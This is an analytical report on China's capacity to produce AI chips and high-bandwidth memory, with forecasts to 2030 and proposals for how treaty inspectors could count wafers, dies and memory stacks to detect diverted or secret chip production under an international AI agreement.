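A fab prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them, so SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their light has a longer wavelength, so SMIC patterns the finest layers in several passes, and each extra pass adds cost and a chance of error.

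Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who work with the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cut open a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, they report about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than in the N6 process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. But N6 is several generations old. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips reaches about 224 million, according to Epoch AI, which expects this twofold lead to last through 2030. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could reach 138 million with its next process and 164 million with the one after, though each would be harder and more expensive than the last.

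SMIC's other difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. If faults fall on a wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of faults per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Large dies therefore fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same fault density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table applies that fault density to Huawei's chips, assuming a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

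| Chip | Die area | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip (one die) | 137 mm² | 70% | 320 | 320 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies) | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C (two dies) | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 7 |

This probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, than for the 910C. The yields are only illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its fault density and Huawei may be able to use dies with a few faulty parts switched off. TechInsights is more pessimistic. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), it expects N+3 to yield too few large dies to be viable for data-centre chips. However, Epoch AI reports that one version of the 950, with N+3 dies, was in mass production by early 2026, so low yields evidently make the chip expensive but do not prevent Huawei from making it.

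SMIC's capacity may not limit the number of AI chips Huawei can make very much, even if yields are low. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), conservatively estimates that SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month on 7-nanometre-class and better processes in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, that takes about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. If only 5 percent of the dies worked, it would take about 25,000 wafers a month, or some 40 percent.

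Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, nevertheless describe SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and calls it China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry (a fab that makes chips for other companies). Wafers and memory could each limit different companies, since a small chip designer may be unable to get wafers from SMIC while Huawei has dies waiting for memory. In a crisis, the government could redirect wafers from phone chips to AI chips.

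More fabs may soon be able to make these dies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reporting that these fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's within a year. James still calls SMIC the only foundry of its class, but that doesn't settle whether Huawei's fabs have outproduced it, because they would mainly supply Huawei rather than outside customers.

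All these fabs depend on foreign machines. Patel and colleagues note that China can still import an ASML model good enough for 7-nanometre dies, and that Chinese companies have stockpiled years' worth of equipment. In late July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unnamed Chinese company had started making an immersion DUV machine, the general type SMIC relies on (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). If the machine works reliably, China could use it to replace worn-out imports. China would still lack EUV machines, which Epoch AI does not expect it to make until after 2030. In any case, printing chips on a foreign lithography machine does not put a foreign mechanism on them. The machine's makers could withhold spare parts and repairs, but this would only slow a violator down, not stop it at once.

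### Memory

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both consider HBM the tightest limit on Ascend production. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far below the American company Micron's. But they estimate that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and that it will use about 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

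Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the HBM dies CXMT makes from those wafers pass inspection and that 70 percent of the stacks made from the passing dies work, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Dies can crack, warp or overheat during stacking, and these problems get worse as CXMT moves from eight-die stacks to the twelve-die stacks that more advanced chips need.

CXMT's low HBM output is also a commercial choice. Ordinary DRAM currently has higher profit margins, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing did not mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. The company could afford to expand, because it listed in July 2026 and later reported a profit of 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion), according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). A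 government preparing to leave an agreement could order CXMT to make more HBM even if that reduced its profit.

The lack of EUV machines restricts memory less than logic, at least for now. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* notes that Micron made DRAM without EUV up to its 1β generation. CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Wang and colleagues consider that generation equivalent to 1α, the one before 1β, though they expect its yields to suffer.

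Reports disagree about whether China already makes HBM in volume. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and had sent samples to Huawei. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) found that technical barriers were delaying CXMT's HBM3, and that a second Chinese company, JHICC, was working on the older HBM2. The Investor cites a report that CXMT is producing the more advanced HBM3E, but CXMT has not confirmed this, and nobody has disclosed the volume or yield. On November 25, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the source. A verifier would want to know the source, because an undisclosed domestic producer and a smuggling route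 would require different inspections.

Huawei can also use less HBM by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has fast memory that moves 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR probably uses a slower type, similar to the memory in phones, that moves 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the step in which a model reads a prompt before answering. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, so slow memory causes less delay. Much of pre-training has the same property, so a violator might also use the 950PR for training, though somewhat more slowly.

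### Packaging and large systems

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, according to Epoch AI. China can also still import many of the tools for hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins dies directly, copper to copper. But packaging is getting harder. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, while SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package, and one fault during assembly can ruin the whole package.

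In the longer term Huawei wants to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is already trying this on phone chips, but the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and draw about 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an Ascend. At the fault density above, about half of two-die stacks would work if the dies were phone chips, but only about 1 percent would if each die were 800 square millimetres.

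Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips over a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, and a system with up to 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, neighbouring chips exchange data much faster than distant ones, so performance depends heavily on how well software places related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that Epoch AI would need to judge the system.

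### Software and training on Ascend chips

A fast chip is of little use if software can't keep it busy. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and have tested it on very large training runs for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. The best-known failure was at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. As recently as June 2026, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running models but struggling with training.

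Since then there have been some successes. In July 2026 Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, which it had trained on Ascend chips. The model has 505 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 18 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Huawei trained it on about 34 trillion tokens, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total comes to:

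6 × (18 × 10^9) × (34 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took, nearly four times MIRI's limit for new models, and less than 1 percent of what Grok 4 took. 智东西 notes that the model still trails the best ones on complex software engineering.

In November, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It trained the model from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's software, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The model tied for third place in a Chinese ranking of agent skills. If China Telecom used as many training tokens as Huawei did, training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

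In June, a Huawei-led team in Shenzhen reportedly did a smaller job, post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). The project reached utilisation above 30 percent (IT之家, *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型*, 2026). At that rate, the cluster would need five days to reach 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for further training of existing models.

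These runs show that Huawei's software can now handle a training run on thousands of chips. They are weaker evidence that China can make such chips alone, since a teardown of a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. There is also no comparable evidence for runs on hundreds of thousands of chips, where failures and delays are harder to manage. But experience is spreading quickly. China Telecom published a 32-page report on its methods, and Huawei has released the code it used for pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

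### How many chips Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the memory Huawei can get. For each source of memory, it works out which Ascend chip the memory fits and how many of those chips Huawei could complete. In the table, each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100e, based on its 8-bit speed. The 910C does not support 8-bit training, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and counts it as about 0.8 H100e.

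| Memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from earlier purchases and smuggling | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The total is more than the roughly 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips that existed at the end of 2025. It also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, but they are much faster and amount to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would add to China's total. If Huawei accounts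 for 80 percent of the AI compute China makes, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model, the national total is about 1.1 million H100e.

The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. CXMT's HBM capacity is growing so fast that its average for the year is well below its level at the end, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for these two effects cuts the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

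### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how much AI compute China can make in 2026 range from about 120,000 to 880,000 H100e, mainly because they include different kinds of memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 200,000 to 240,000 H100e. In March 2026, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* estimated that a million Nvidia H200s would give China about four times as much compute as it could make that year. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this implies that China could make about 250,000 H100e.

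Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese HBM will provide only about 120,000 H100e, but its memory estimate is closer to SemiAnalysis's than this figure suggests. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips hold 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes in total, while the 910Cs in the SemiAnalysis forecast would hold 32 to 38 million. Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets only three quarters of CXMT's HBM explains most of the difference. However, the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Both may be too high if Downing is right that China still had no HBM in volume in late November.

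Adding the 950PR, which has slower memory, raises Epoch AI's figure to about 500,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis left such chips out of its forecast because it considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and for serving them at large scale. A verifier should probably include them, because a violator may accept a chip that no commercial developer would choose. The remaining 380,000 of the 880,000 H100e total depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the foreign memory that Huawei bought before the controls to run out in 2026. The 500,000 figure is therefore a better guide to what China could produce alone.

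### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI also forecasts Huawei's output using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. The forecast excludes smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. It starts from these assumptions about CXMT:

| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | Huawei's share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

On this basis, Huawei would make just under a million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM and would get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty intervals, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028. Huawei would do somewhat better at running models, which depends more on memory speed. Measured that way, its output in 2028 would equal 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2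 percent of Nvidia's.

Smuggling would not close the gap. If Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese makers in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100e. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

Epoch AI makes only a rough estimate for 2030, based on optimistic assumptions. It assumes that China will make 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, though some analysts expect 1.4 million, and that 30 percent will go to HBM. It also guesses the speed and memory of a chip that Huawei has not yet described. On these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

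Huawei said in September that a version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Ma. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips, and Epoch AI expects it to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. While memory is scarce, a new design increases the total computing power Huawei can produce only if it delivers more computing power per gigabyte of memory.

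A government decision to shift CXMT's production from ordinary DRAM to HBM could have a larger effect. The forecasts assume some official pressure to make more HBM, but they also assume that CXMT keeps using most of its wafers for ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity once CXMT has the equipment to convert its production lines. Twenty million stacks would supply 2.5 million Ascend 910Cs, or about 2 million H100e. Converting the lines would take time and require some tools that export controls restrict, but a state planning to break an agreement could begin years ahead.

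### Matching American output and breaking an agreement

A violator only has to exceed an agreement's threshold, so comparisons with Nvidia are a better guide to whether China can compete in an open race than to whether it can break an agreement. The table shows how much training China could do in a year with one year's chip output, once all the chips were running, and how quickly it could make enough chips for two violations. It assumes 30 percent utilisation, as in the Shenzhen project, instead of the 40 percent used for Nvidia chips. At 30 percent, a training run of 10^27 FLOP requires about 107,000 H100e running for a year, and one of 10^24 FLOP requires about 107.

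| One year's output | H100e | Training FLOP in a year | Time to make chips for 10^27 FLOP | Time to make chips for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 11 months | 8 hours |
| 2026, including slower memory | 500,000 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 11 weeks | 2 hours |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 9.4 × 10^27 | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 2030, optimistic | 12–18 million | 1.1–1.7 × 10^29 | 2–3 days | 3–5 minutes |

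Even the lowest estimate for 2026 would give China about twice as much training compute in a year as Grok 4 used, and the estimate for 2028 about 19 times as much. If China also had to run its own experiments, a project with a final run of 10^27 FLOP would need between 470,000 and 1.1 million H100e for a year, based on the research shares that Denain and Wu found. On this estimate, a supply equal to 1 percent of Nvidia's would be enough, or nearly enough, for a whole frontier project at 2026 scale.

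Estimates of what China could train are more certain for small violations than for large ones. Huawei has already trained a model that exceeds MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster like China Telecom's would pass that limit in six days. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in one year would need about 210,000 Ascend 950s working together, roughly 26 times as many chips as China Telecom used. DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggests this would be difficult. But 53,000 chips would be enough over four years, and China would have time to fix its software during a halt.

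For an agreement about the balance of power, comparing China's chip production with Nvidia's is useful only if Nvidia can keep producing. If both countries can make as many chips as they like, an extra million Chinese H100e in 2028 would hardly affect the American lead. But an agreement might freeze both countries' holdings at their levels from the end of 2025, about 14 million H100e in the United States and 1.9 million in China. By secretly making a million H100e a year, China would then increase its capacity by half in the first year and double it in about two.

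China could hardly keep its entire output secret, but it would only need to hide the chips it diverted. Diverting 11 percent of Huawei's output in 2028 would give it 107,000 H100e that year, and diverting about one chip in 10,000 would give it 107.

### Other states

No other state makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself, because every leading fab relies on ASML's machines and on equipment from several countries. But a state that already has the machines could keep producing chips for some time.

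South Korea is probably closest to self-sufficiency. Samsung makes both advanced logic dies and HBM, and SK Hynix, also Korean, is a leading HBM supplier. Taiwan has the strongest logic and packaging industry, with TSMC holding almost 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chip capacity, according to IFP. But Taiwan would need HBM from Korean companies or Micron.

The United States relies on TSMC to make and package almost all its leading AI chips, but it has a domestic alternative in Intel, which is already shipping processors made with its 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner rank 18A well ahead of SMIC's N+3 in density. Micron, another US company, makes HBM, though it produces much of its memory in Asia. Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for Intel's process, and Intel has little experience making large AI chips for other companies. Even so, the United States could probably produce a hundred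 thousand H100e a year without Taiwan more easily than China can without foreign memory.

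## Monitoring chip production inside an agreement

If an agreement lets factories keep making AI chips, inspectors have to make sure every new chip carries the mechanism and enters the register. This should be easier than finding chips that have already been made. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, and inspectors could track new chips from the moment they leave those factories.

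### What the proposals require

One article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the treaty's technical body track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. The body would also monitor HBM factories. Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could confirm that production had stopped with satellite images and electricity data.

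The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Parties could normally sell each other chips, but each sale of equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Chips last a few years, but a state that joined, built up its factories and then withdrew could make new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues also considered a complete ban on new AI chips, but even that would need inspectors to check that fabs weren't making them.

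Aarne and Petrie propose registering fabs and some of their machines, with random inspections to check that each machine is on its registered production line. Their strictest measures apply to factories that make guarantee processors, the chips that enforce flexHEG's rules. Machines there could be locked to one approved design. Each bloc would keep an observer on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Batches would be randomly assigned to testing laboratories, and finished devices would be randomly assigned to customers. About one device in 1,000 would undergo much longer tests, including detailed imaging of its circuits.

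To get sabotaged devices through, an attacker would have to corrupt the machines unnoticed, steer the batch to a friendly laboratory and avoid detection in the final sample. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that production won't be the weakest point. That seems right for large batches, but a batch of 100 sabotaged devices would escape the final sample nine times in ten. The tests also can't prevent AI chips from being made without a guarantee processor, so inspectors have to count the chips as well.

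### Seven counts

Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex they have not written. Inspectors could count at seven points and compare the results:

| Point of control | What inspectors count | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other tools | Machines, and wafers passing through each | Suppliers' sales and service records |
| Wafer starts | Blank wafers entering production | Wafer purchases and machine logs |
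| Good dies | Dies that pass testing | Dies printed, minus rejects |
| HBM | Stacks that pass testing | Memory wafers used, minus rejects |
| Packaging | Finished chips and guarantee processors | Dies and stacks used |
| Scrap | Rejected wafers, dies, stacks and chips | The losses reported at each step |
| Shipment | Serial numbers leaving the site | Packaging output and new register entries |

Inspectors can use the first two counts to catch a fab that under-reports its production. If a design needs 50 lithography passes per wafer and the machines log 5 million passes, the fab has processed about 100,000 wafers. If it declares only 90,000, it has to explain the other 500,000 passes. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply so that inspectors don't have to rely on the fab's own logs.

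A fab could hide chips more easily by underreporting its yield. Huawei's expected output of Ascend 950s in 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers at the illustrative yield of 35 percent used earlier. Those wafers would hold about 6.1 million dies, of which about 4 million would fail. By reporting a yield of 34 percent, the fab could hide 61,000 good dies, enough for about 15,000 H100e. Yields vary too much for inspectors to detect this from the percentage alone. But the scrap would contain 61,000 fewer dies than the reported yield implies, so inspectors should count the rejected dies, retest a sample and watch the rest being destroyed. MIRI's rule that broken chips count as working until their destruction is certified should also cover rejected dies and memory stacks.

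Hidden dies also need memory, so if inspectors count high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as carefully as dies, a violator has to cheat in two factories, often run by different companies. But an agreement that tracked only HBM would miss Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses slower memory.

Inspectors can use the packaging count to check whether chips contain the mechanism. With flexHEG, a site that uses 10,000 guarantee processors should produce 10,000 protected AI chips and no others. If the mechanism is part of the logic die, inspectors need to check before packaging. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest pulling sample chips midway through production to look for it.

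All this would reveal yields, which chipmakers guard closely. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored missile production less intrusively, by posting monitors outside the fence at three assembly plants to check what came out, with X-rays if necessary. According to Baker, 30 monitors lived and worked near the plants. Posting 30 at each of 20 fabs would take 600 people, far fewer than the 3,180 needed to replace network cards in both countries within seven months.

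But missiles are much easier to spot at a gate than wafers. One person can carry a standard box of 25 wafers. At the yield above, that box contains enough good dies for 625 Ascend 950s, or about 310 H100e, which is three times what a violator would need to break MIRI's training limit within a year. Fabs would therefore need inspectors inside as well as at the exits.

### From the fab to the data centre

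Fabs often send wafers to other companies for cutting and packaging, and there are more of these companies than leading fabs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chain of custody in which each holder signs for the wafers or dies it receives. If some go missing, the last holder is responsible. The chain ends when the chip's number is recorded in a register under its final owner's name.

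The register also has to identify that owner. According to IFP, TSMC made over three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. An accurate count at the fab would not have prevented the violations, because the problem was who received the dies. Smuggling after shipment is a similar problem, which is why MIRI's draft tracks chips until installation.

Inspectors also need to know where a fab begins and ends. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC buildings, which made them effectively one fab, although the United States had sanctioned only one of them. Under an agreement, a state could similarly declare one such building and leave out its neighbour. Baker recommends checking floor plans during and after construction, as nuclear inspectors do. These checks would also help inspectors find undeclared machines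 in a hidden room.

### Switching a phone-chip line

The quickest way to make undeclared AI chips would be to use a production line that already makes phone chips. SMIC has made both Huawei's phone processors and its Ascend AI chips on 7-nanometre-class processes, according to SemiAnalysis. Switching requires new masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, but little or no new equipment. A government could order the switch, and CSIS considered it inevitable that China's military would gain access to the production technology behind Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip.

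If a fab switched from phone chips to AI chips, satellites and electricity meters would probably show no change. An inspector inside the fab would notice quickly, because Ascend dies are at least about three times the size of phone dies. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips have distinctive circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors therefore need access to every line capable of making AI chips, including lines that officially make none. They could also register the masks, or extend the machine locks that Aarne and Petrie propose for guarantee processors.

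Without such access, a small diversion could matter. Five percent of SMIC's advanced capacity for one month, or 3,000 wafers, would yield dies for about 37,000 H100e. Three months of diversion at that rate would provide enough dies for a training run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, if the state could also obtain the memory and packaging.

### Building a secret fab

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today to build a secret fab for frontier chips, because such fabs are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They give no figures, but recent projects support their view. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. A less advanced fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took over two and a half years and was planned for about 1,700 staff. A large fab can draw around 100 megawatts,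 as much as a data centre with about 70,000 H100s.

A violator could use a smaller plant. At the illustrative yield, making 107,000 H100e in a year would take about 700 wafers a month, and making 107 would take nine wafers in total. But even nine wafers require at least one machine for every step and engineers who can make the process work. A state that wanted so few chips would do better to take them from a declared fab's test wafers, so inspectors should count those wafers too.

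Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become more feasible as violations require less compute. They argue that a fab would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips, so hidden data centres would become a problem before secret fabs did.

Inspectors could also look for a secret fab by tracking the supply of chipmaking machines. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could prevent covert production for years. Tracking only EUV machines would not work for China, which makes its AI chips with older DUV machines. Inspectors would have to track those as well, although many fabs use them for ordinary chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that weak checks after sale let Chinese fabs keep restricted tools. Inspectors could therefore start with suppliers'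 records, but they would also have to visit the machines.

A secret fab would have to draw skilled people away from their usual jobs, and they are harder to replace than machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and suggest checking where they work.

### Domestic tools and older processes

These checks become much weaker once a state makes its own machines. When ASML sells a machine to a Chinese fab, it keeps a record that Beijing cannot alter, but a sale between two Chinese companies leaves no such record abroad. Inspectors would then need to monitor the tool factories too, counting the critical parts that go in, such as lenses and lasers, and the machines that come out. MIRI's draft allows for this because it covers "key inputs to chip production". It also restricts research into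 better chip fabrication, but that would not stop a company from copying a machine it already knows how to build. A Chinese immersion DUV machine is reportedly in production, so it is worth taking an inventory of tools early.

Older fabs pose a different problem because their machines are already widespread. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, uses a 12-nanometre process. It has about an eighth of an H100's 16-bit speed, yet OpenAI used V100s to train GPT-3. About 630 of them could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation. Reaching 10^27 would take 630,000 V100s. They would draw around 380 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is more than three times what H100s would need.

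Monitoring 14-nanometre-class processes and better would probably be enough for a halt at today's frontier. MIRI's limit requires broader monitoring, and its draft counts chips made at 28 nanometres or below as advanced. Google's first TPU, made at 28 nanometres, could run models but not train them. A modern design on the same process might do better, but it would still need many chips and a lot of power.

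### Leaving openly, and how much warning others would get

A state willing to leave the agreement does not have to hide its production. No mechanism can stop a country with its own fabs from openly making unprotected chips, as Aarne and Petrie concede, so inspectors in the fabs can only give other governments time to respond.

That time depends partly on how long chips take to make. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to get from wafer start to a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The state then has to install the chips. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. A state that had already prepared the building and power supply might need only a month.

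The table shows the estimated time from withdrawal to a cluster that can complete 10^27 FLOP in a year. The estimates are based on China's 2026 output without foreign memory and Nvidia's total output for the same year.

| Stage | Ascend, new wafers | Ascend, wafers already in production | TSMC-made chips, new wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First finished chips | 8 months | Almost at once | 3 months |
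| Enough chips for the cluster | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | Days |
| Installation | 1–4 months | 1–4 months | 1–4 months |
| Total | 11.5–14.5 months | 3.5–6.5 months | 4–7 months |

The eight-month production cycle gives less protection than it seems to, because a state that withdraws can finish the chips already in production and leave out the guarantee processors. If China makes 500,000 H100e a year and each chip takes eight months, about 330,000 H100e are in production at any time. The state could also speed up production by giving AI wafers priority over other work. TSMC takes three months, which suggests that the cycle could be shortened.

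Designers could recover some of the warning time by building part of the mechanism into the logic die. Wafers already in production would then contain it, and the state would have to start again with a new design to make chips without it. Packaging the dies in another country would also help, since that country could stop returning finished chips.

The United States would already face that problem because it depends on TSMC. Taiwan's position in a treaty with China would be delicate, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. If Taiwan accepted similar inspections of its fabs, the United States could not secretly order unprotected chips there.

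MIRI's draft would also let the Executive Council limit annual production to replacements for ageing chips and a modest expansion, so that no state could build up the capacity to leave the agreement quickly. The limit might change China's production very little. If between a sixth and a third of China's 1.9 million H100e failed each year, it would need 320,000 to 630,000 H100e to replace them, about as much as it can now make without foreign memory.

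## Stockpiling before an agreement takes effect

A state that expects an agreement can stockpile chips before the rules take effect. Those chips may be exempt or unrecorded, even though identical chips bought later would need a mechanism and an entry in the register. The longer the talks last, the more chips each side can stockpile.

Stockpiling is also a cheap way to prepare for possible limits, because the buyer can run the chips during the talks and keep or sell them if the talks fail. Old chips normally lose value, but a shortage can reverse that. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the price of an Ascend 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 later, even though Huawei had a newer chip on sale.

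Much of the stockpiling would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in chip purchases. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year from about 31 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in mid-2026, it would increase by about 50 million during a year of negotiations. At the recent American share of 78 percent, 39 million of those would go to the United States, and concealing 1 percent of them would leave 390,000 H100e outside the agreement. China can make only about 500,000 H100e a year without foreign memory, so it has more reason to buy chips abroad while it can.

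US export controls have already set off several races to stockpile chips, even though Chinese companies had to guess when the US would act. A treaty could make the race worse, because a government negotiating it helps choose the date it takes effect.

### Dies from Taiwan

US rules barred TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, so Huawei ordered them through shell companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million logic dies. In March 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* put the number at more than 2 million, based on information from government officials. Epoch AI values the 2024 purchases, made through a company called Sophgo, at roughly $500 million. The purchases ended after TechInsights and TSMC discovered the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips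 from TSMC*. In January 2025, a new US rule limited production of such chips to approved customers.

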